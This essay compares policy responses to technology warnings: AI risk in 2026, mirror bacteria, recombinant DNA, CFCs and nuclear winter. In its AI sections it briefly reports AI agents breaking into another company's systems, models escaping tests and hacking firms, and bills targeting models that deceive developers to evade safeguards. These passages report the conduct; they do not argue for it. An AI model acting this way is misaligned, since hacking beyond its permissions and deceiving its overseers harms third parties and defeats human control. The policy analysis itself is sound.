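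The signers' argument combines Good's and Vinge's. AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow them all down. So the signers' one request was for the US government to back an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the ..." of automated AI development.

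They wanted the option of slowing down to be available in an emergency, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that the laboratories should start designing mechanisms for slowing down without waiting for the US government.

This request is better than the pause letter's in one respect, because an existing institution, the US government, could carry it out. But the signers named no agency, programme or budget. "Support" could mean a speech or a treaty negotiation, so in July 2027 an outsider could tell if the government had done nothing but would struggle to tell whether it had done enough. The signers could have asked CAISI to publish, by a fixed date, a method for verifying that a rival had stopped a training run.

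Like DuPont with CFCs, the AI companies have a commercial reason to want rules that cover everybody. That doesn't make them insincere, but it means they gave up little by signing, unlike the biologists of 1974.

### A resignation and a frightened Congress

Six weeks later, on 8 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said on X that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had resigned after four months to raise the alarm, and given up his shares. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that current employees backed him. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. Amodei set out his case in an essay, and by mid-September the leaders of all the major AI companies were calling for slower development and urgent federal legislation, according to Hashim, Irwin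 and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*.

Nobody can yet check Coxon's prediction, but there was already some evidence for a weaker claim, that developers cannot reliably contain their systems. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described another incident, from May, that OpenAI had known about for weeks without disclosing. These incidents made loss of control easier to imagine, but they are far from showing that humanity will die out.

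Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session, Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, and others pointed to their existing bills. But the House would sit for only four more days before the November election, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of hurrying. Many Democrats spoke of AI as an issue for 2027.

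The warning also put some people off. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a modest response, a select committee, partly to spare committee staff the work of learning about AI.

Eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They had first proposed mandatory government testing of powerful models in 2025 (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

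The most promising effort was a draft bill by Senate negotiators. It would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive because President Trump still opposed regulation. That week he dismissed calls for regulation as part of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. In October, a deal on a reported bill by the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar still seemed far off, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026).

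### The voluntary accord

Two weeks after that outburst, Trump signed an agreement on AI safety with six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies made voluntary promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures resemble the way listed companies check their accounts. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

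The administration also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October the task force told laboratories to report incidents and began work under a 120-day deadline. Hashim and Irwin (2026) note in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it commissioned a report on risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models at its first meeting. The task force is an official inquiry, at step two, though it could become a standing body.

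The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some after a meeting in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

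The accord remains at step three, although its dates make the promises much easier to check. A reporter can ask on New Year's Day who the auditor is. But a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 30 December and assigning no work, since the commitments don't set a date by which the auditor must finish. They also don't bind companies that never signed, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

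Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. It kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

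An evaluator working inside a company can notice things that a published framework leaves out, but the company decides whether to invite one. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom reported being told that the problem was how they communicated with METR. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Which account is right would matter less to an evaluator with a legal right of entry. Senator Adam Schiff of California had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation should require independent monitors for every company.

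### The bills pending in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress or close to it by early December. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike most federal proposals from a few months earlier, none would override stronger state laws.

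| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Central requirement | Oversight without binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Government safety standards, applied before internal use as well as release |
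| Stage | Revised text released in November | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a much longer draft in June, and Obernolte introduced its core in July as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under that version, a new under secretary would license private organisations to verify companies' safety practices. A summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) shows how much the drafters had absorbed from the older essays. Its list of incidents that companies must report includes loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. According to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients, the commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan's revision adds the danger of AI systems improving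 themselves, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the request in *Pacing the Frontier*. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources they put into developing them, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The signers wanted an international effort, and an American limit would not slow a Chinese laboratory. But other countries are unlikely to negotiate over a limit that the United States has no legal power to impose on its own companies.

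The bill's worst defect is delay. The secretary's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028. Some people expect AI to be able to train its own, more powerful successors by the summer of 2027, a year earlier. They may be wrong, but a law written for that danger should be in force before then.

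The schedule will probably be worse than that. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The companies also have their own drafts. Anthropic had been circulating one that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged much weaker than FRONTIER. It might even make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. Amodei had signed one of the strongest warnings of the summer, so the draft is a reason to read the laws that people propose as carefully as the warnings they give.

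### China, Paris and the United Nations

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would not slow AI development within China. It looks more like a move in a trade rivalry than a response to warnings about losing control of AI.

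The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November is a pledge, which puts it at step three. Six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would alert one another to serious incidents, but they agreed on no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among those who did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The deadline makes his appeal easier to check than most, but he cannot make any government take part.

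### What caused these responses?

The evidence that warnings led to new institutions or rules is strongest for those of 2023. Sunak quoted the extinction statement when he announced the British institute, and European lawmakers answered the pause letter while drafting their rules. The evidence for the letter's influence in Europe is weaker, because ChatGPT had already made the gap in the draft hard to ignore and some proposals for filling it were older than the letter.

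California's law, SB 53, has a longer chain of causes. The Center for AI Safety had published a one-sentence statement that made no request, but its lobbying arm later co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill with many requirements. Newsom vetoed that bill, but the expert group he appointed afterwards supplied the approach behind SB 53. The campaign for SB 1047 therefore probably led to SB 53, though SB 53 is a weaker law.

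The effect of the warnings is much harder to isolate in 2026. The Commerce Department's action in June looks like a security decision, but outsiders can't be sure without the administration's records. Security also mattered in Congress. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Trahan decided to support Obernolte's draft after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. She was responding to a demonstrated capability, and she made her decision before *Pacing the Frontier* or Coxon's post appeared.

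Lawmakers constantly cite incidents when explaining their proposals. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that followed the July break-in. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains of models that escape from tests and hack other companies. Her co-sponsor Beyer gives equal weight to incidents and experts' warnings, and Schiff had also mentioned both in September. Politicians choose which reasons to give in public, and a break-in is safer to cite than a forecast of extinction, so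 their statements may understate the warnings' influence.

The dates are better evidence. On 23 July, five days before *Pacing the Frontier*, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill-switch bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a proposed ban on superintelligence by 4 September, four days before Coxon's post. Most of the solutions that members promoted that month already existed, as Kingdon would have predicted. Coxon brought attention to them, but attention alone did not get any of them a vote. The SAFE and MONITOR drafts came later and are stronger, so the alarm may have made members more ambitious.

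Coxon probably had more influence on the accord than on any bill. Trump called the demands for regulation a conspiracy in mid-September, then signed a safety agreement at the end of the month. The resignation, the companies' appeals and polls showing widespread fear of AI all came shortly before the signing, and a national election was five weeks away. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke at the signing about the need for public confidence in the technology, which suggests that voters' mood mattered to the companies too. Public fear and the approaching election also help explain why the White House chose something it could announce within days.

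The election may turn out to matter most. Democrats won and will control Congress from January, which removes the House leaders who declined to schedule a vote. Campaign groups favouring AI safety had become major donors by October, while their best-known opponent, Leading the Future, reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Some of the safety groups' money presumably came from people who had taken the earlier warnings seriously, but voters had many other reasons to change the majority.

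The older warnings may have influenced officials mainly by giving them a way to understand the incidents. In another decade, a program that broke into a company's computers would have been a matter for the police and the insurers. Members of Congress instead saw a machine escaping its makers' control, as Vinge had taught people to see it. Nobody can test how they would have reacted without the warnings, because every country that had the incidents had already heard them.

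## Mirror bacteria: a warning issued before the technology exists

On 28 July 2026, the day that employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the White House released a policy that bars federal funding for creating "mirror organisms". No such organism exists, and nobody yet knows how to make one. Biologists had issued their best-known warning about them only nineteen months earlier.

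### Life of the opposite handedness

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be a cell in which all of these molecules were reversed. Evolution works in small steps and can't reverse them all at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory.

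On its own, a mirror cell would work as well as an ordinary one. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explained that the danger lies in how other living things would respond to it. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and reversed molecules fit immune receptors badly. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they did not reliably trigger antibody production.

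Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. If it barely reacted to mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. They also might not need to be adapted to a particular species, so the same bacterium might infect people, livestock and crops.

Outdoors, viruses and amoebae keep ordinary bacteria in check. Natural viruses could not infect a mirror cell, and many predators might be unable to eat one. Mirror bacteria would have trouble finding food because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness, but Adamala and colleagues think that freedom from predators could make up for this in some places. The bacteria would then spread like an invasive species, evolving and repeatedly infecting people and animals.

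Every step in this argument is uncertain, as "Confronting risks of mirror life" acknowledges. The paper says it "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, but it does not predict them. It adds that even a much less successful mirror bacterium could do irreversible harm.

They also considered whether designing mirror bacteria to need a substance found only in laboratories would make them safe. This might prevent most accidents, but other people could later remove the safeguard or copy the method without it. They did not expect to be able to stop an outbreak either. John Glass, one of the signers, told *Scientific American* ("Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn") that none of them had thought of a countermeasure effective enough "to save the biosphere".

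### From a grant proposal to a warning

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in northern Virginia to think of daring projects for the National Science Foundation to fund. They came up with mirror bacteria, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a magazine article by Stephen Ornes. That year the foundation made two grants, together worth nearly $4 million, to teams in California and at Yale. Their stated aim, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), was to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". The same year, Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including those of mirror bacteria.

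Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that scientists warned in 1992 against making mirror organisms. The United States, the European Union and China still went on to fund projects on mirror life.

The warning of December 2024 was much harder to overlook. Thirty-eight researchers from ten countries signed it, and a 300-page technical report supported it. The signers included two Nobel laureates, 16 members of national academies and some recipients of the 2019 grants, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Two signers, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had once hoped to help create mirror life. Most of the group wrote that they had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

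Researchers who renounce a goal are probably sincere, but that doesn't make their ecological claims correct. These researchers also gave up less than the biologists of 1974, who postponed experiments they were ready to do. The mirror-bacteria researchers judged that the capability was at least a decade away, and two of them later put it at 10 to 30 years. According to the Congressional Research Service, they estimated that getting there within ten years would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years and cost almost $3.8 billion.

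Adamala and colleagues recommended prohibiting research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and asked funders to make clear that they will not fund it. They also wanted limits on producing the most important components, and asked governments to consider monitoring purchases of certain materials and passing new laws. They did not want new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and might serve as longer-lasting drugs, and they wanted most work on synthetic cells to continue.

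Any funder of biology could tell that the request applied to it, even though the signers did not name a particular agency. Each funder could grant the request on its own, and an outsider could check whether it had by reading its rules.

### Conferences, statements and refusals

In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined the signers in a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. Two of the original signers reported this in Think Global Health and added that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. In June, most attendees at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris agreed that nobody should make such organisms. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American science funder, announced in November that it would not support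 work towards them, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has taken the same position.

International bodies took up the subject too. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium in 2025. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, a paper from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, proposed a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could cross them. Germany's biological safety commission was more reserved. It accepted that mirror bacteria could pose serious risks and called for a broad scientific and public debate.

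| Response | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies workshop | September 2025 | 1 |
| UNESCO committee's recommendation of a moratorium | 2025 | 2 |
| UN advisory board's proposal for a forum | March 2026 | 2 |
| Statement after the Asilomar meeting | February 2025 | 3 |
| Renaissance Philanthropy's refusal to fund | November 2025 | 3 |
| US ban on federal funding | July 2026 | 4 |

The workshop ranks lowest because it lasted two days and its participants made no joint findings. Renaissance Philanthropy's refusal binds anyone who wants its money, but the organisation can reverse it at any time.

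The signers were responsible for much of this activity. Eleven of them advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to continue the discussion, and the fund asked the National Academies to hold the workshop. David Relman, another signer, co-wrote *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment commentary that called the emerging consensus a rare policy opportunity. Matthew Nicotra signed the warning and then worked on *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), which the research organisation RAND published in November.

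This persistence probably helps explain why interest has lasted two years. But it also makes the agreement among the many reports and statements look more independent than it is.

### A footnote in an American policy

The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July and made it public eight days later. It bans funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which, according to a footnote to the definition, "includes creation of mirror organisms".

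Scientists applying for federal money must now state in writing whether their proposal falls within the definition. If funded work unexpectedly turns out to fall within it, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write detailed guidance.

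This is an enforceable condition, at step four, and it reverses the government's 2019 position. It does not cover everyone, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take a new statute. Institutions that receive federal money must report any such research they do with other funds, while those that receive none are only encouraged to adopt similar oversight. The footnote also leaves out the signers' request for limits on key components.

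The warning most likely led to the ban, a short, easy addition to a rule that was coming anyway, much as Kingdon would have expected. It certainly did not cause the policy as a whole, which carries out an executive order on gain-of-function research. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' record of the workshop, includes the virologist Michael Imperiale's account of how the older dispute over that research revived during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people suspected a laboratory accident. The evidence for the warning's influence is in the footnote. Officials had little reason to mention a hypothetical organism there unless somebody had told them about it, and "mirror organisms" is the term the signers used.

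In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service had already asked how a federal policy on risky biology, due to take effect that May, might apply to mirror life. The July 2026 policy replaced that one. Alta Charo, a law professor who spoke at the workshop, also said the government could use funding conditions to influence research, but warned that it loses this influence as it pays for less research.

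### Scientists who are not convinced

Glass has said "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life would be a very bad idea. People agree much less about how dangerous it would be. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told *Scientific American* that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He also doubted the value of raising an alarm so long before anyone could build them.

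Ellington may be right about most soils and oceans, but the signers' argument requires only a few places where the bacteria could persist, and an infected animal might be one of them. Ellington later suggested at the workshop that making one particular component might be a red line, so he does not oppose every limit, despite his scepticism about the forecast.

The objection that mirror life is still far off is weaker. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes one expert who does not take the threat seriously at all because nobody has come close to making mirror life. The signers agree that nobody has. In the same article, Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, made the more careful point that nobody knows whether such organisms would be viable or stable outside controlled conditions. That uncertainty gives equal reason to doubt confident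 predictions of catastrophe and of safety.

How the immune system would respond is the disputed question that researchers could do most to settle. The body makes an enormous variety of antibodies, and material that the National Academies prepared for the workshop cites evidence that some of them prefer right-handed amino acids. People might therefore produce antibodies against mirror bacteria, but nobody has tested this. Even an antibody that fits may not be enough, because the body must make enough of it in time, and the signers expect the mirror form to weaken the signals that start production.

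Researchers can study some of these reactions with individual mirror molecules, and the signers want them to. The signers also asked for detection methods, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a possible one in November. But experiments on molecules won't show how a living mirror bacterium would fare in a forest. Researchers can remove some of the uncertainty only by making the organism, which the signers want to prevent.

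This makes it hard to say when a moratorium should end. Charo argued that a pause without criteria for lifting it is a disguised ban. The signers would reconsider if "compelling evidence" of safety appeared, but have not specified what evidence would be enough. It would be more honest to call their proposal a ban they are willing to revisit. A ban is reasonable if the danger is as great as they fear.

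Other objections concern the scope of a ban. Charo recalled that badly worded bans on human cloning in the 1990s also covered ordinary laboratory work. A rule against all "mirror biology" would similarly stop useful drug research. The American policy mostly avoids this problem by naming organisms rather than molecules. The problem will return if governments try to restrict components, because biologists disagree about which ones bring a mirror cell much closer. One participant in the workshop thought it was too early even to identify ways to reduce the risk. The Congressional Research Service also warned that a moratorium in one country could encourage scientists to move to another.

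### What the case can test

The people who warned about mirror bacteria knew the field as well as anyone, and they spoke at least a decade before the danger could arise. Hardly anyone had to give up income or a current project, and no mirror bacterium had harmed anybody. One government adopted an enforceable rule in less than two years. If the warning had produced only conferences, it would be difficult to believe that institutions are much more likely to act when the warning comes from experts and few people have to give anything up.

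The American ban counts against the idea that institutions never act until something goes wrong. It is not a clean test, because the pandemic had already made American officials receptive to limits on dangerous biology. A better test would be a country whose scientists heard the same warning but which was not already rewriting its rules on gain-of-function research. If European and Chinese funders also refuse to pay for mirror organisms, that will suggest that features of the warning itself mattered. If they are still only issuing statements several years from now, the American ban will look more like a lucky by-product of another dispute.

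While the ban inconveniences almost nobody, it is also hard to tell whether governments support it because they trust the specialists or because they have little reason to object. Suppose that in 2035 a company finds that mirror bacteria would be the cheapest way to make a valuable drug. If governments kept their bans and extended them to private laboratories, that would suggest the specialists' judgement mattered in its own right. If officials exempted the company without new evidence of safety, the earlier agreement would seem to have depended mainly on how little the ban inconvenienced anyone. If Congress restricted private work only after an accident, that would support the view that experts can secure a rule by argument when it inconveniences almost nobody, but need an incident to secure a more burdensome one.

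## Which features separated the warnings that led to action

Binding rules or standing bodies followed four of the seven warnings: those about recombinant DNA, CFCs, AI since 2023 and mirror bacteria. The other three, about nuclear winter, self-copying nanomachines and intelligent machines before 2015, led at most to studies, grants and voluntary principles. The years in the table run from each warning to the highest step it reached. The nanotechnology column covers only the machines that Drexler and Joy feared, because the later rules on small particles dealt with a different danger.

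| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Nuclear winter | Nano-technology | Machine intelligence before 2015 | AI since 2023 | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest step | 4 (later 5 in Britain) | 5 | 2 | 2, arguably 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Years taken | 2 | 4 for American sprays, 13 for the treaty | About 1 | 3 after Joy, 17 after Drexler | 52 after Good | About 2½ | Under 2 |
| Who warned | Leaders of the field | Two chemists new to the atmosphere | Atmospheric scientists and a famous astronomer | An engineer and a computer scientist | Mathematicians, philosophers, a few computer scientists | Leading researchers and company heads | Specialists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror life |
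| How near the hazard was | Experiments ready to start | Cause in daily use, worst harm decades off | Any day, if war came | No working design | Decades off, by most estimates | Systems in use, extreme harm disputed | At least ten years |
| Request | Specific, to the NIH | Specific, a ban | Specific, but to no single body | Broad | Mostly none | Mostly broad | Specific, to all funders |
| Existing lever | Grant conditions | Product safety laws | None over both arsenals | Grant conditions, unused | Grant conditions, unused | Emergency and export powers | Grant conditions |
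| Who would bear the cost | The warners' own field | Chemical firms and customers | Two superpowers' armed forces | Researchers in three fields | Hardly anyone | A few large companies | Hardly anyone |
| Expert agreement | Broad on precautions | Partial, then broad | Broad, then partial | Little | Little | Split | Broad on a ban |
| Organised opposition | Little at first | Strong | Strong | Some, from promoters | None | Strong | None |
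| Rivalry between states | Weak | Commercial | Extreme | Weak | Mostly hypothetical | Strong | Weak |

Some of these entries are debatable. A literal reader could move the early essays up to step four because of the Stanford programme on AI, and a stricter one could move AI since 2023 down because the new laws limit little. A feature deserves less trust if small changes like these would stop it from matching the entries.

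### Fame, truth and nearness

Fame helps a warner get attention, but attention is only the first step toward action. Carl Sagan's fame helped him get hearings and official studies, but Norbert Wiener was also famous and got no official response. Molina and Rowland were newcomers to atmospheric chemistry, and their warning led to a treaty.

Whether a warning was correct doesn't explain the pattern either, because officials have to decide before anyone knows who is right. The ozone warning was correct and the recombinant DNA warning was largely a false alarm, yet both produced lasting rules. The nuclear winter warning has held up better than the fear of engineered *E. coli*, but it changed no government's weapons policy.

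Hansen and Tickner describe an even clearer case of fast action on a mistaken warning. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the 1918 virus, and one of them died. The director of the Center for Disease Control wrote a memorandum that compared four courses of action and recommended one. On 24 March, after the experts he consulted voted unanimously in favour, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country and asked Congress for $135 million. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, but his committee never properly discussed the idea. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the vaccinations in December, after about 40 million people had received them, because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease.

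That warning was about a germ rather than a technology, but it included a specific request, the experts in the room agreed, and it reached a president who could ask for funding. Officials acted within two months of the first cases.

Officials also did not always deal with the nearest danger first. A nuclear war could have started on any day of 1983, whereas biologists thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, yet only the warning about mirror bacteria led to a rule. The long lead time may have helped, since banning something that nobody can make yet disrupts very little.

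### Requests and levers

A specific request is not enough to produce action. Sagan's was as specific as any of the others. He named a number of warheads that the world's arsenals should fall below, but no single government could bring them there. It is also not enough for an institution to have the power to act. The agencies that funded nanotechnology and the Pentagon agency that funded early AI research could have attached safety conditions to their grants, but none of them did, and none of the prominent warners asked them to.

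The two features fit the cases much better together. Action followed where somebody put a specific proposal to a body that already had the power to carry it out. The biologists did this themselves both times. Molina and Rowland asked for a worldwide ban that nobody could impose, but within months an environmental group used their finding to petition the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

The AI warnings since 2023 fit this pattern more loosely. The pause letter and the extinction statement contained nothing that an official could simply sign. Others supplied the proposals, including a lobbying group that co-sponsored a California bill and members of the European Parliament who were already amending a draft law. Somebody has to turn a warning into a request, but it need not be the person who gave the warning.

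This result depends on whether lawmaking counts as a lever. If it does, every warning had one, since any legislature can pass a law, and the feature can't explain why only some warnings led to action. If it doesn't, California and the European Union acted on AI without a lever. The safer claim is that a lever makes action quicker, because nobody has to assemble a new majority. Officials using existing powers took two years to act on recombinant DNA, less than two on mirror bacteria and less than four on spray cans. President Biden's reporting order came seven months after the pause letter. The ozone treaty, which needed the consent of many governments, took thirteen years.

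A lever is also much easier to recognise after somebody has used it, as with the export controls of June 2026. A historian who looks for an unused lever in the failed cases will usually find one too, as nanotechnology and early AI show, so the harder question is often why nobody thought of using it.

### Cost, agreement, opposition and rivalry

A low burden alone does not lead officials to act on a request, but the size of the burden seems to predict how much of the request they grant. A ban on mirror bacteria would burden hardly anyone, and it came quickly. The early essays on machine intelligence asked for nothing burdensome either, yet no rule followed. American regulators at first banned CFCs from spray cans but not from refrigerators, the AI laws mostly require documents, and the American rule on mirror organisms leaves out their components.

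Recombinant DNA is the exception. The NIH's rules placed a real burden on working scientists. These scientists had asked for rules and helped write them, which probably made them more willing to accept that burden.

Institutional action followed expert agreement on what to do more closely than agreement on the size of the risk. In 1984 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory of nuclear winter, but nobody could agree on a remedy short of near-total disarmament. The biologists at Asilomar disagreed about how dangerous recombinant DNA was, yet voted for precautions by a large majority. Specialists on mirror bacteria also disagree about the danger, but most accept that nobody should make them. Agreement on a remedy is not essential, however, since the AI laws passed amid open disagreement about both the risk and what to do.

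Organised opposition delays and narrows rules. DuPont fought the ozone theory for years, and AI companies and their allies have spent heavily to oppose regulation, but governments adopted rules in both cases. Wiener's warnings led to no rules even though nobody lobbied against them.

The effect of rivalry between countries is harder to judge because only two of the cases involve much of it. Neither superpower gave up warheads because of warnings about nuclear winter. Competition with China has not stopped American states from making AI companies publish safety plans, but no government has limited how fast its own companies may develop AI. Rivalry may block only the rules that restrict what the rivals are competing over. In the ozone case, commercial competition helped the treaty.

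### Features that arrive together

The two biological cases are alike in almost every row of the table. In both, specialists warned and made a specific request, public money paid for the research, experts largely agreed on a precaution, hardly anyone organised against it at first, and states were not competing. Both cases therefore fit the view that consensus produced the rules and the view that grant conditions did. Separating these explanations would take a case in which specialists agreed but nobody controlled the money, or one in which a lone outsider made a precise request to a willing funder, and none of the seven cases fits either description.

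These features probably all come from the technology being new. When a field is still mainly academic research, its specialists know one another, and it has few funders and few products to defend. Collingridge would have called this the stage at which control is easy. If this explanation is right, the warnings that led to action had an advantage mostly because of the technology's age, which a warner cannot choose.

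The pair of request and lever might also match the cases by luck. The comparison covers ten features, counting fame and truth, which make 45 possible pairs. If a coin toss decided whether each feature was present in each case, the chance that a given pair would appear together in all four cases of action and in none of the other three would be (1/4)⁴ × (3/4)³, or about 1 in 600. The chance of finding at least one such match among the 45 pairs would be roughly 1 in 13. The real chance is higher, because entries such as "broad" and "specific" leave room for judgement, and because the AI case fits the pair only if someone other than the warner may supply the request.

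The combination is still the best candidate, partly because an official who receives a proposal within his powers can approve it the same week. But the combination needs to be checked against cases other than the ones that suggested it.

### Two appeals about the atomic bomb

Officials may also respond more readily when a warning offers them something. The early essays on machine intelligence, for instance, did more to encourage founders of AI companies than to produce regulation. Two documents about nuclear weapons provide a more direct test, because the physicist Leo Szilard worked on both and both went to the American government. They were private, so neither is strictly an early warning, but they show how officials treated different requests from similar people.

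In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein prepared a letter telling President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium now looked achievable. They warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. They also suggested a "permanent contact" between the administration and the physicists working on chain reactions, and described where to find good uranium ore (letter reproduced in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). According to DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter by hand on 11 October. DocsTeach also repeats the common view that the letter launched what became the Manhattan Project.

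Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt deserves only part of the credit for the US atomic bomb project. Roosevelt largely met its request by setting up an advisory committee on uranium the month he received it. But the committee began with only $6,000, and the full effort started after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practicable.

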